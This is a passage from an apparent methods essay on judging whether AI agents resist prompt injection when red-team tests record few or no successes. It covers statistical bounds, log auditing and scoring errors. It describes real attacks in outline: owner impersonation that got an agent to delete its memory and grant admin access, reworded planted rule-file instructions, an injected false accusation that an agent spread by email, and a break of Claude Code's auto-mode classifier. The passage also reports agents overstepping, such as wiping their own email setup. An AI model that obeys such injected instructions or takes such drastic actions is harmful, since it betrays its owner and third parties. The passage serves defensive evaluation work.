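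Six failures give a bound of 39%. Counting all six is defensible for the system as a whole, because the spam filter is part of the defence against a stranger. Once an attacker has found a way past the filter, only the last four attacks are relevant, and the bound is 53%. Even four may be too many, because the third attack was meant to run up Berman's bill, not to make the agent do anything. Excluding it raises the bound to 63%.

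Pliny adjusted each attack after seeing the last one fail, so the test counts as a single campaign, for which the bound is 95%. The test also gives almost no information about the agent's own resistance, because a separate model scanned incoming messages and quarantined the suspicious ones before the agent could act on them.

Pliny had expected at least an 80% chance of success. If that forecast was well calibrated, the chance of failure was at most 20%, and Berman's system was probably harder to break than most. But the forecast may have been too confident, and one result isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

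Stork.AI's account is a weak source for the details. Apart from the confusion over the number of attempts, it presents Berman as OpenClaw's developer. But the bounds are so wide that one more or one fewer attack would hardly change the conclusion.

### Twenty researchers and two weeks

The third exercise gave its attackers much more freedom. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents with email accounts, storage, a command line and access to the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two, Doug and Mira, on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and many of them tried to make the agents misbehave. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches.

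The experiment made attacks easier than they should have been by giving untrusted people direct access to the agents' chat channels, which OpenClaw's security recommendations advise against. The agents could also rewrite their own operating instructions. Shapira and colleagues weren't trying to estimate failure rates and did not document every unsuccessful attempt, so nobody can calculate an attack success rate from their results. They did record how close some failed attempts came to succeeding.

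| Attack that failed | Similar attack that succeeded |
|---|---|
| A researcher took the owner's display name in a channel where the agent Ash already knew the researcher | The researcher used the same name in a new private channel |
| A researcher planted instructions in a rule file, and Ash refused to follow them | The researcher reworded the instructions |
| A researcher asked the agent Jarvis for a Social Security number in an email | The researcher asked for the full email |
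| A researcher asked Doug to move a file | The same researcher asked Mira, which ran on the same model |

Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded by contacting the agent Ash in a new channel. In the shared channel, Ash had checked the user's Discord ID, which stays the same when the display name changes. In the new channel, it had no record of the earlier suspicious requests and accepted the display name without checking anything else. The attacker then got Ash to delete its memory and configuration files, change its name and hand over administrative access.

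The researchers would have learned very little about the second channel from more attempts in the first. A tester could have recorded a hundred failures there and calculated an upper bound of 2.95%, and the first person to open a private conversation could still have compromised the agent. Shapira and colleagues use this case to explain their warning that "a failed attempt doesn't mean it can't happen".

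The rule-file attack took more patience. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added special days on which agents were supposed to do certain things, such as try to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time when told to consult the document. The researcher then rewrote the instructions, sometimes using Ash's stated reasons for refusing, until Ash complied. In this small sample, the attack succeeded on about half of individual attempts, but in every case once the researcher kept trying.

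#### Attacks that never worked

Other attacks failed every time. On 10 February one researcher tried to get Ash to spread malicious instructions to other agents, using encoded text, an image, fake configuration commands and false claims of authority. Ash refused more than 14 variations. If those were independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate would be about 19%. On the same day, according to the dates on the study's logs, another researcher took over Ash by changing a display name.

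Ash also refused to forge an email's sender address, no matter how the researcher justified the request. Jarvis refused to alter stored emails, although it had earlier disclosed the private information in them.

The agents Doug and Mira correctly rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They then confirmed their decision by messaging the owner's Discord account, one of the accounts the sender had described as stolen. If the story had been true, the impostor would have given the same answer, so this check wouldn't have protected them in a real takeover.

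On the project's website, also titled *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira (2026) objects to calling such cases failed experiments, because the agents "got it right". That is a fair description of the outcome. But a refusal based on a bad check is weaker evidence that the agent will resist the next attack than a refusal based on a good one, and a count of failed attacks doesn't distinguish between the two.

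The count also depends on what the testers score. In one case a researcher asked Ash to keep a password secret, then pressed Ash to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup, but the message stayed on the provider's server. If the testers had checked only for a leaked password, as HackMyClaw checked only for a leaked file, they would have recorded another success for the defence.

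#### An upgrade and a suspended account

OpenClaw was upgraded during the study. Before the upgrade, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and a person had to restart them or trigger them by hand. An attack that relied on a scheduled task could therefore have failed in the first week even if the agent did nothing to resist it. Shapira and colleagues date the upgrade to 10 February, but the website's timeline gives 8 February. Jarvis refused to alter the stored emails on 9 February, so it could have been using either version.

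After the two weeks were over, a researcher posing as Ash's owner invented an emergency, accused a named person of planning violence, and told Ash to spread the warning as widely as possible. Ash emailed its contacts and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The post never appeared because Moltbook had temporarily suspended the account for unrelated reasons. Anyone who checked only Moltbook would have counted a failed attack, although Ash had done everything the attacker asked and the emails had gone out.

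### Many cheap attempts and a few persistent attackers

HackMyClaw remains good evidence about one kind of attacker, someone who mails the same injection to thousands of strangers. Such an attacker is in much the same position as the challenge's participants, with one or two tries per target and no reply. The participants tried false emergencies, fake support requests, impersonation and several languages, and none of it worked on Opus 4.6 with a short set of instructions. The owner of a similar assistant can reasonably worry less about such mailings than before the challenge. But at a success rate of 0.05%, a mailing to a million assistants would still compromise 500 of them on average.

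Doug and Mira ran on the same model and framework as Fiu, but they carried out most of what strangers asked of them, including running commands and transferring files. A researcher also brought down an email server by sending them about ten large attachments. Their owner had not given them Fiu's list of prohibitions, though, and Shapira describes the agents as having a mandate to help any researcher who asked, so it is debatable whether all of this counts as compromise. The complete takeover and the rule-file attack both happened to Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, and Opus 4.6 may well be harder to break.

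But unlike Fiu's attackers, the researchers could also hold a conversation, start with requests that looked harmless, and use each refusal to improve the next attempt. Irarrázaval noted that most of the attacks on Fiu were one-off messages, and thought that a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than someone who sent 20 variations at once. The rule-file attack on Ash supports this, and the bound of 0.05% does not apply to a patient attacker.

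## Attempts that never tested the agent: rate limits, typos and tool updates

Unlike the strangers who emailed Fiu in the HackMyClaw challenge, a red team that works with the agent's owner can usually find out whether an attack arrived, because the owner has logs from the mail server, the agent and its tools. If nobody reads those logs, the team will record an attack that bounced as a failure, just like one the agent resisted.

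### From sending to scoring

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) defines log analysis as the systematic tracking of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs during a test. When a red team fails to break an agent, the main purpose of log analysis is to find out how far each attempt got.

| Stage | Question for the log | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | Did the attack leave the red team's computer? | The red team had used up its quota |
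| Delivered | Did it reach the inbox, page or file that the agent uses? | A spam filter removed it |
| Read | Did the text enter the model's context? | The agent finished its task without opening the file |
| Well formed | Would it have compromised an agent that obeyed every word? | The attack named a file that doesn't exist |
| Acted on | Did the agent try to do what the attacker wanted? | The agent refused |
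| Completed | Did the action take effect? | The mail server was down |
| Scored | Did the scorer record the outcome correctly? | The scorer searched for the wrong address |

An agent shows resistance at the "acted on" stage. Failures elsewhere usually tell the owner little about it.

An attack can fail to reach the agent without anyone noticing. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a benchmark of indirect injections and found that 39 of its 43 attacks had never reached the agent. The software inserted an attack only if a free-text field matched one of four exact phrases. Otherwise it ran the scenario without the attack, gave no warning and counted the run as a trial. If such a benchmark recorded no successes, a tester who counted all 43 attempts would calculate an upper bound of 6.7% on the success rate, but the four attacks that reached the agent would support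 a bound of 53%.

Reading is harder to check than delivery, because an agent can have access to a file and never open it. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) offers a precise criterion for reading, the first step at which the injected text is in the agent's context. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) found that an attack's odds of success fell by a factor of about three for each extra turn before the injected text was due to appear. Some of that decline may reflect not resistance but the fact that agents on shorter tasks could finish before they reached the text. One of the few successes at the third position came in a task that needed three tools anyway.

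Sometimes an agent leaves a message unread because it looks suspicious, as Fiu did after a few hundred attacks. That counts as resistance, so the log should record why the agent didn't read a message.

Even the "acted on" stage can mislead. *Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 900 prompts meant to make agents use their owners' resources, such as computing time or paid accounts, for an attacker's goals. The attacks succeeded 89.6% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 70.0% on Gemini-3.5-Flash, but this may not mean Gemini is safer. When attacks failed, Gemini gave a safety-related response only 4.8% of the time, compared with 50.7% for GPT-5.5. Those responses made up about 1.4% and 5.3%, respectively, of all the runs that could be evaluated. In most of the other failed attacks on Gemini, it never used the resource and raised no objection. A clearer request or a more capable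 model might make many of those attacks succeed.

### Rate limits favour short attacks

A rate limit cuts off long attacks more often than short ones. If each message has a 10% chance of hitting the limit and ending the attempt, a one-message attack finishes 90% of the time and a 20-message attack only 12% of the time. The completed attempts are then mostly short, although long conversations may be more dangerous.

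In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), four language models each attacked a deliberately vulnerable server 100 times. During Claude Sonnet 4's attacks, Anthropic's servers became overloaded and rejected 91 of the model's 1,135 calls. These rejections affected only 8% of calls but cut short 39 of the 100 runs. The 32 worst-affected runs lasted 3.2 steps on average, compared with 16.1 for successful runs. In all 58 runs without an overload, the model broke into all three of the target server's services.

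Erdem's software had logged each overload as "REFUSED", and an early draft reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude. Erdem withdrew the figure after reading the full logs, where all 91 entries contained the same overload message. The rejections had also arrived in about half a second, while Claude's real replies took two to five seconds. The mistake was about the attacker's behaviour, and everyone knew the target was weak. If the target had been an agent of unknown strength, the same 39 runs could easily have been mistaken for successful defences.

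Limits on retries matter too. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), the original injections succeeded on 0.49% of tasks against GPT-5.5, but an attacker who could revise the injection over up to 64 attempts per task succeeded on 65%.

### Malformed attacks

A typo often invalidates an attack if it is in an address, a file name or a command, but rarely if it is in an ordinary word, because language models understand most spelling mistakes. Red teamers can check an attack by sending the same text to a test agent that has been told to obey everything. If that agent does nothing harmful either, the attack could not have worked.

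Automated attackers can make many such mistakes. *RedCodeAgent* (2025) describes an attacking agent that could run on different language models. Badly formatted parameters caused 35.92% of its tool calls to fail when it ran on a LLaMA model, but only 0.03% when it ran on GPT-4o-mini.

Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, had a language model write injections for 215 scenarios involving business software such as Gmail and Salesforce. In tests on the Gemini 3 Flash family, 75 attempts produced no usable attack because the attacking model reached its output limit before finishing. They raised the limit and reran those scenarios. They could not repair another 14 attempts in the tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

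They write that such failures "do not represent target resistance", but they say in one place that they excluded the 14 from the total and in another that they counted them as failures. Sonnet's published success rate of 32.1% matches 69 successes in 215 scenarios, and no whole number of successes in 201 would give that figure, so they must have counted the 14 as failures. Leaving those out would raise the rate to 34.3%.

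Twelve scenarios in an earlier version of the same benchmark mentioned things that didn't exist, such as a "Project Alpha channel". Some agents reported that the channel was missing, while others invented a substitute and carried on. Rewriting the scenarios changed success rates by at most three percentage points, but a tester who compared two agents on those 12 alone would have measured how they handle references to things that don't exist.

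### Tool updates

The software around an agent's model, often called its harness, includes its instructions, tools and permission checks. An update to any of these can change how the agent responds to the same attack, even if the model stays the same.

*Safe Personal RSI* (2026) measured the effect of updates by replaying 140 attacks on each version of an agent's harness. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna committed no violations with its original harness, which puts an upper bound of 2.1% on its violation rate. After a "stress" update, adopted by a procedure that considered only usefulness, it committed 12 violations, a rate of 8.6%, or about four times the earlier bound. Updates aren't always this harmful. A different update produced only one violation, as did the stress update on the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. But the owner can't tell from the old test how harmful a new update is.

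*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested the same model against the same attacks in two coding tools, Claude Code and Copilot CLI. Claude Code did better on one attack because it gave the model a chance to act on its reasoning before installing anything. Copilot CLI did better on a close variant because its instructions led the model to flag an untrusted web address. An update that adds one of these safeguards and removes the other could therefore make some attacks harder and others easier, and the average success rate might barely change.

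### Agents that obey but don't finish

An attack can fail even when the agent obeys the attacker. For example, an unrelated account suspension stopped Ash's post on Moltbook. *Bad Memory* (2026) likewise attributes one failed attack to "a limitation in execution capability" and warns against treating the failure as better security.

Papers differ in how they score an agent that adopts the attacker's goal but doesn't complete it. The scoring instructions in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) count any step towards the goal as a successful attack, while *MUZZLE* (2026) has a separate "partial" category for these cases. The separate category is more useful for interpreting a null result, because the owner can then find out whether a lasting defence, such as a permission check, stopped the action or a server happened to be down.

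If an agent obeyed one attack out of 120 and only a temporary fault prevented the damage, the team can no longer report that the agent resisted every attack. The upper bound rises from 2.5% to 3.9%.

Some agents can't carry out any instructions, including the attacker's. Shaw gave four models ten trivial tasks that required tools, and qwen2.5-coder:7b failed all ten because it never produced a valid tool call. Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable. Its attack success rate would be low because it fails at tool use in general, so a low rate wouldn't show that it resists attacks.

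### Scoring errors

The benchmark that Shaw audited also had a faulty scorer. It counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, even if the user's task required that tool. Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs by checking what the agent had done with the tool, and the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. Attacks on one small model, llama3.1:8b, had a reported success rate of 62.8% on the old benchmark and 0% on the corrected one, although the model had read the injected text in 41 of 43 attacks. Shaw cautions that the 0% applies to fixed, fairly subtle attacks and doesn't show that the model is safe.

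Those errors made agents look worse than they were, but scorers also miss successes. When Dingeto and Leeney had a second model rescore 86 attempts that the first had marked as failures, it scored 11 as partial successes. Narrow criteria can also hide successes. In one test in *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), an attack meant to flood a mailbox with unwanted drafts counted as a success only if at least ten appeared, so an agent that wrote nine would have passed.

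#### How a noisy scorer should behave

Let *s* be the scorer's sensitivity, the share of real successes it catches, and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of failures it wrongly flags. If the true success rate is *p*, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reported rate is

*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

*Agentic Security* gives 30% as the false positive rate of typical pattern-matching scorers, so such a scorer should flag about 36 of 120 attempts even if no attack works. The chance that it flags none is 0.7¹²⁰, which is less than one in a billion billion. A tester who gets no flags should suspect that the scorer never ran or that it received empty transcripts. If every attack failed, a believable result would be a few dozen flags that somebody read and found to be false.

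Reading this scorer's alarms takes time, and if 5% of attempts succeed, only 14% of the alarms are genuine. *Agentic Security* recommends passing them to a second scorer that makes different kinds of mistakes, which raises the genuine share to 57% in its example. The first scorer catches 90% of real successes and the second catches 85% of those it sees, so together they catch only about 77%. The second scorer is useful to a team with too many alarms to read, but it weakens a null result. For 120 attempts, the upper bound on the attack success rate rises from 2.7% with the first scorer to 3.2% with both.

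#### Attempts that nobody could score

Scorers sometimes can't judge an attempt, for instance because a call returned an error, a provider blocked the response, or the output was in a format they can't read. *Agentic Security* found that red-teaming software often records these attempts as failed attacks. This is especially misleading because an attack is more likely to have been working when the provider blocked or cut off the response.

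If a share *u* of the successful attacks can't be scored, the scorer's sensitivity falls from *s* to *s*(1 − *u*). With *s* at 90% and *u* at 50%, the scorer catches only 45% of real successes, and the bound for 120 attempts becomes 5.5%. *Agentic Security* proposes a separate "unscoreable" outcome, so that the report shows how much of the test couldn't be scored. If the provider's filter also protects the deployed agent, the owner may reasonably count a block as a successful defence, but only after checking that the block came before the harmful action.

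### Friction that real attackers also meet

Some obstacles exist only in the test. A real attacker doesn't share the red team's quota, and will correct a mistyped address once an attack fails to arrive. Other obstacles are part of the deployed system, and leaving them out of the calculation would make the system look weaker than it is.

| Friction | Do real attackers meet it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
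| The red team's own quota | No | Exclude the attempt and send it again |
| A typo in the attack | Only until they notice it | Correct the attack and send it again |
| The deployed spam filter | Yes | Count the attempt for the whole system, but not for the agent |
| The deployed rate limit | Yes, but they can wait | Count it as a delay |
| Human approval of each payment | Yes | Count it for the whole system, and test whether people approve bad requests |

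The share of attack emails that a spam filter stops needs its own estimate. If the filter stops 90% of them and at most 2.5% of the rest compromise the agent, then at most 0.25% of all the attack emails sent will succeed. That limit is fair for mass mailings, but once an attacker has found a way past the filter, as Pliny did in Berman's test, the limit is 2.5% again. Both estimates also have to come from the same kinds of attack, because the emails that get past a filter may be subtler than the ones it stops.

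A rate limit in the deployed system protects mainly against impatient attackers. If it allows *r* attempts a day and each succeeds with probability *p*, the usual formula for repeated attempts gives a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)ʳᵈ of at least one success after *d* days. With a success rate of 1% and 20 attempts a day, an attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding on the first day and a 99.8% chance of succeeding within 30 days. The limit is more useful if somebody investigates the accounts that keep hitting it, because attackers who keep trying then risk detection.

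### A log of 400 failures

Published exercises tend to document these problems one at a time. Erdem describes overloads, Dingeto and Leeney describe malformed attacks, and *Agents of Chaos* includes an upgrade halfway through. The following hypothetical log combines all three.

A red team makes 400 attempts on an email agent and reports no successes. An audit finds that the team's own quota blocked 140 attempts and that 35 contained errors that would have made them fail on any agent. Another 105 reached the agent before an update to its email tool. The remaining 120 were valid attempts on the current version.

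| Attempts counted | Effective number | Upper bound on the per-attempt rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 400 | 0.75% |
| All that reached the agent in working order | 225 | 1.3% |
| The same, with pre-update attempts at half weight | 172.5 | 1.7% |
| Valid attempts on the current version | 120 | 2.5% |

The audit more than triples the bound, although no one has found a weakness. The valid attempts may also be an uneven mix of attacks, which a single bound doesn't show. If the quota left 110 single messages and only 10 long conversations among the 120 valid attempts, the bound is 2.7% for single messages and 26% for long conversations.

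The same audit gives the team's effective hours, the time it spent on valid attempts. These need not be 30% of the total hours worked, because a blocked message may take seconds while a long conversation may take an afternoon.

#### How much older attempts are worth

To give the 105 older attempts half weight, the owner treats them as 52.5 attempts on the current version and solves

(1 − *p*)¹²⁰ × (1 − *p*)⁵²·⁵ = 0.05.

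Giving older attempts partial weight is defensible if the owner can explain why the update should matter little, and chose the weight before seeing the results. An update that changes how the email tool displays dates probably leaves most attacks facing the same defences. If the update changed the model, its instructions, its permissions or the way it receives incoming text, the older attempts should get no weight. Half weight would have been too much for GPT-5.6 Luna. Its 140 clean replays would have counted as 70 and given a bound of 4.2%, half the rate observed after the stress update.

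Half weight also sets the limit too low if the owner thinks the older attempts are equally likely to be fully relevant or worthless after the update. Averaging those two cases gives a limit of about 2.0% instead of 1.7%, because high success rates remain plausible mostly if the older attempts are worthless.

It is usually better to rerun some of the older attacks on the current version than to argue about how much weight to give them. If the team reruns just 30 and they all fail, it has 150 valid attempts and a bound of 2.0%.

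### Deciding which attempts to leave out

Clinical trials have a similar problem, because some patients who are supposed to take a drug never do. An intention-to-treat analysis still counts them in their assigned group, while a per-protocol analysis includes only patients who followed the treatment plan. Researchers testing whether a drug works usually prefer intention-to-treat, because patients who don't follow the plan tend to differ from those who do, and leaving them out undoes the benefit of random assignment. But intention-to-treat can make a drug look safer than it is, because people who never take it don't get its side effects.

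The 0.75% bound counts all 400 attempts, including those lost to rate limits and typos, so it resembles an intention-to-treat result and describes what happens when this particular team attacks. The 2.5% bound covers only attempts that reached the current agent in working order, as a per-protocol result would. Intention-to-treat is preferred mainly because it preserves random assignment, a reason that hardly applies here because red teams don't assign attacks at random. An owner who wants to assess the agent should rely on the 2.5% bound but also publish the full count, so that readers can see what the team left out.

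Someone doing a per-protocol analysis can choose the exclusions to suit the conclusion they want. Suppose that two of the 400 attempts had succeeded. A reviewer who excluded 380 of the failures as too weak would turn a success rate of 0.5% into 10%. If no attempt succeeds, each exclusion raises the upper bound on the success rate, which suits a company that sells further testing. An owner in a hurry to launch has an incentive to keep every attempt in.

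Each exclusion should therefore be based on evidence in the log that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as an error code, a missing delivery record or a version number. Ideally, whoever decides on exclusions doesn't know whether the attempt succeeded. A weak attack that reached the agent intact still counts as an attempt.

In Erdem's data, whether a run counts as cut short by overloads depends partly on whether it succeeded. Erdem counts 39 such runs, but 42 runs hit at least one overload. The other three recovered and succeeded, so they are counted as successes. The difference hardly matters here because every run without an overload also succeeded. In a test with few successes, keeping disrupted runs only when they succeed could greatly exaggerate the success rate.

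### Repairing the test

Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to correct. The owner can freeze the model, the harness and the tools during the test, and record their versions with every attempt. If an urgent security update arrives, the team can start a new count. Shaw's software blocks a test if there is nowhere to insert the attack, if the agent's task would never lead it to the infected file, or if no possible action could meet the criteria for success. It also saves every tool call with its arguments, so testers can rescore old runs without repeating them. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments when they re-examined published jailbreaks because the existing logs weren't detailed enough.

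It helps to read the logs while the test is running. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) had to drop one agent from its analysis because the discovery that the agent's software contained examples from the benchmark came only after the evaluation had finished. Dingeto and Leeney run two simple scenarios before every experiment, one that sends an email and one that sends a Slack message, to check that their software and scorer work. These checks would reveal a connection that is broken at the start, but not a quota that runs out on the second day.

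A positive control spread through the whole test can catch that. Suppose the team also sends every twentieth attack to an agent built to obey them, through the same accounts and quota. In the constructed log, 225 of the 400 attempts arrived in working order, so about 11 of the 20 controls should succeed. A run of failed controls would show roughly when the quota ran out, early enough to resend the lost attacks. If the team had kept no other records, 11 successes out of 20 would suggest that between about 126 and 308 of the 400 attempts had got through, which would put the bound between 1.0% and 2.4%.

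The obedient agent would not reveal the update, because it obeys attacks both before and after it. It also can't show whether the team can defeat an agent that resists. To test that, the team still needs copies of the real agent with planted weaknesses, ideally some easy to find and some hard.

Once the faults are fixed, the team can resend the 140 blocked attacks, correct the 35 malformed ones and repeat the 105 that predate the update. If all 280 fail, the bound returns to 0.75%, now based on 400 valid attempts. But repeating old attacks leaves out whatever the team would have tried next if its earlier attempts had reached the agent. If the quota cut off long conversations, the team should resume them where they stopped and adapt to the agent's replies.

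## Fixed test sets that recorded zero, and a break that followed

A red team can repeat itself or leave out the one attack that would succeed, even when every attempt reaches the agent in working order. Both problems matter for two August 2026 results about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Claude Code asks the user to approve its actions in manual mode, but in auto mode a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) decides instead. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. On 26 August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), reported an attack on the same mode that worked in 60 to 80% of runs.

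### What Trajectory Labs tested

Anthropic had commissioned the test from Trajectory Labs, an outside company that describes itself in a job advertisement, *AI Red Teamer*, as a "stealth AI security startup" that works with leading AI companies. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times on Claude Code 2.1.205 and OpenAI's competing agent, Codex 0.144.5, the versions available on 17 July. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, for example by leaking sensitive data.

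Anthropic published the results as percentages, from which the counts below follow.

| Agent and mode | Successful attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model | 0% |
| Latest Claude models, no added safeguards | about 2 of 2,160 | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with automatic review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with full access | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

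Anthropic doesn't say whether the 720 attempts were for each model or for all three together. They were almost certainly for each model, because 72 scenarios run ten times each make 720 attempts, and both of GPT-5.6 Sol's rates match a whole number of successes out of 720.

GPT-5.6 Sol serves as a positive control. The same attacks succeeded against it 137 times, so the attacks could work and the scorer could detect a success.

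The control is much less helpful for judging auto mode, because the attacks rarely worked on Claude even without it. Only two attacks succeeded across the three models without auto mode, so at least one model had a perfect score. If auto mode had made no difference and attempts were independent, each model would still have had about a 51% chance of resisting all 720. The result is therefore mainly evidence about the models. On Codex, automatic review cut the successes from 137 to 42, so the same attacks did measure what the safeguard added.

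One likely reason for Claude's low rates is that the attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the test. Gray Swan found in its public competition that attacks which broke weaker models "barely transferred upward". It released 95 attacks that had worked on an open-weight Qwen model but on none of the closed models. Anyone who tried those 95 on Gemini 2.5 Pro would have seen no successes and calculated an upper bound of 3.1% on the success rate, although other attacks in the same competition showed that the model was highly vulnerable.

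### Rehberger's result and Anthropic's reply

Rehberger got Opus 5 in auto mode to run an attacker's code on the user's machine. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that he tested three variants five times each, and Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, counts three, three and four successes. With so few runs, the 95% interval for three successes in five is wide, from 15% to 95%. But even 15% is far above any upper bound on the success rate that the 720 failures could support.

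The 15 runs measure how reliably the finished attack worked, not how hard it was to find, because they exclude any earlier drafts that failed. Rehberger called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

Another researcher, veganmosfet (2026), had already broken the same mode on 12 August, five days after Anthropic's post. *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* reports success in six of ten trials on version 2.1.228. That version is newer than the one Trajectory Labs tested, and Rehberger's was probably newer too, so an update could in principle explain the difference in results.

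That explanation is unlikely, because Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. He paraphrased the company as calling it "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". According to Crosley, Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" and did not treat the attack as a vulnerability to fix. New versions in early September narrowed what auto mode approves without asking, but Crosley found nothing in the release notes to suggest they would have stopped this attack.

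Rehberger thought this reply and the published 0.00% sent mixed messages. Anthropic had warned in its August post that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". But an Anthropic employee had suggested on Twitter, in a remark Willison quoted, that the post should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". The trifecta is Willison's name for an agent that has private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Crosley thinks the reply was honest and that nobody should have marketed the zero as a property of the product, which seems about right.

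The break does not refute Anthropic's main argument for auto mode, that people are worse at catching dangerous commands. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic's research vendor swapped one routine approval request for an obviously dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands and let 116 through. A classifier that misses about one dangerous command in nine can't reduce the attack success rate to zero unless the model rarely attempts anything dangerous.

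### Repeated attempts and the design effect

If the 720 attempts on Opus 5 were independent, the zero-numerator bound would be 0.42%. But a scenario that fails once is likely to fail again, so ten runs of one scenario provide less information than one run each of ten scenarios.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. Let *m* be the number of attempts per scenario and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts on the same scenario. If a single outcome has variance *v*, then the total number of successes in *m* attempts has variance

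*mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ*v*,

where the second term adds a covariance of ρ*v* for each ordered pair of attempts. Independent attempts would have a variance of only *mv*. The ratio of the two is the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives an effective number of attempts, which can go into the formula for the bound. This is a rule of thumb because, strictly speaking, the design effect corrects a variance, not the chance of seeing no successes. For 72 scenarios with ten attempts each, the rule gives the following.

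| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective attempts | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 257 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 (repeats always agree) | 10 | 72 | 4.1% |

The 720 failures can't show which row is right, because estimating a correlation requires outcomes that vary. GPT-5.6 Sol's results for each scenario would at least give an estimate for that model, but Anthropic published only aggregate rates.

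The figures Schneier quoted for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.1% for one attempt and 20% within 15, provide a rough substitute. If success rates vary across scenarios according to a beta distribution, these figures imply a correlation of a little under 0.2. Repeats of a fixed attack are probably more strongly correlated than that, since only the randomness in the model's output differs between them. A bound between 1.2% and 4.1% is therefore more sensible for Opus 5 than 0.42%.

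With a correlation of 0.5, running each scenario 1,000 times instead of ten would have lowered the bound only from 2.3% to 2.1%. Running 720 scenarios once each would have lowered it to 0.42% with no more attempts than the actual test used, provided that the scenarios really differed.

Still, repeated runs are good at catching unreliable attacks. An attack that works 60% of the time has a 40% chance of failing once, but only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing ten times in a row. Crosley notes that Rehberger's attack was not among the 72 scenarios. If one of them had contained an attack as effective, Trajectory Labs would almost certainly have seen it succeed.

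### An attack outside the set

The 4.1% bound limits the average success rate over attacks like the 72 in the test, so it is compatible with an attack that works 60% of the time. An attacker who has found such an attack has no reason to use an average one. No choice of ρ can account for the gap between the two figures.

Suppose one in a thousand of the attacks a tester might write works 60% of the time, and the rest never work. The average success rate is then 0.06%, well below every bound in the table, and a random sample of 72 attacks would contain no working attack 93% of the time. Someone who knows a working attack will use it every time and succeed in 60% of attempts.

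Random picking is a generous assumption, because the testers might never have thought of an attack like Rehberger's. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, at first treated the attack as prompt injection, but later accepted a reader's objection that the model never followed malicious instructions from the attacker's website. He now calls it a "confused environment attack". Crosley adds that every step looked reasonable by itself, so a classifier that judges one action at a time had little to flag.

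If Willison's reader is right, Rehberger's attack does not contradict what Trajectory Labs found about prompt injection. But an attacker who runs code on the owner's machine has compromised the agent, whatever the attack is called. The distinction also does not obviously cover the earlier break, which veganmosfet presented as prompt injection.

Rehberger also saw auto mode make things worse in a few runs. Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the attacker's program, but the classifier blocked its command. Counting the attacks that a safeguard stops would not reveal this kind of failure.

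The two breaks came within three weeks of Anthropic's post, but they are not enough to estimate the campaign probability. Nobody knows how many other researchers tried during those weeks and gave up, and people rarely publish their failures. The breaks show that a skilled attacker can succeed, but not what share of skilled attackers would.

### Large collections of similar attacks

A bigger test set would help if it covered more techniques, but bigger sets often contain more versions of the same ones. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that most benchmarks for injection attacks on agents come with a fixed set of attacks, and that most automated attackers try to maximise successes without explicitly aiming for varied techniques.

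*PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) investigated what this does to a collection of attacks. It used two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which each train a language model to write injections by rewarding it for successes. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, PISmith broke 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

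He and colleagues then retrained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that had not been used in their training. The best method against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, while the best method against the other copy hijacked it in 11. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that simple attacks had already hijacked the original model on these 40 tasks.

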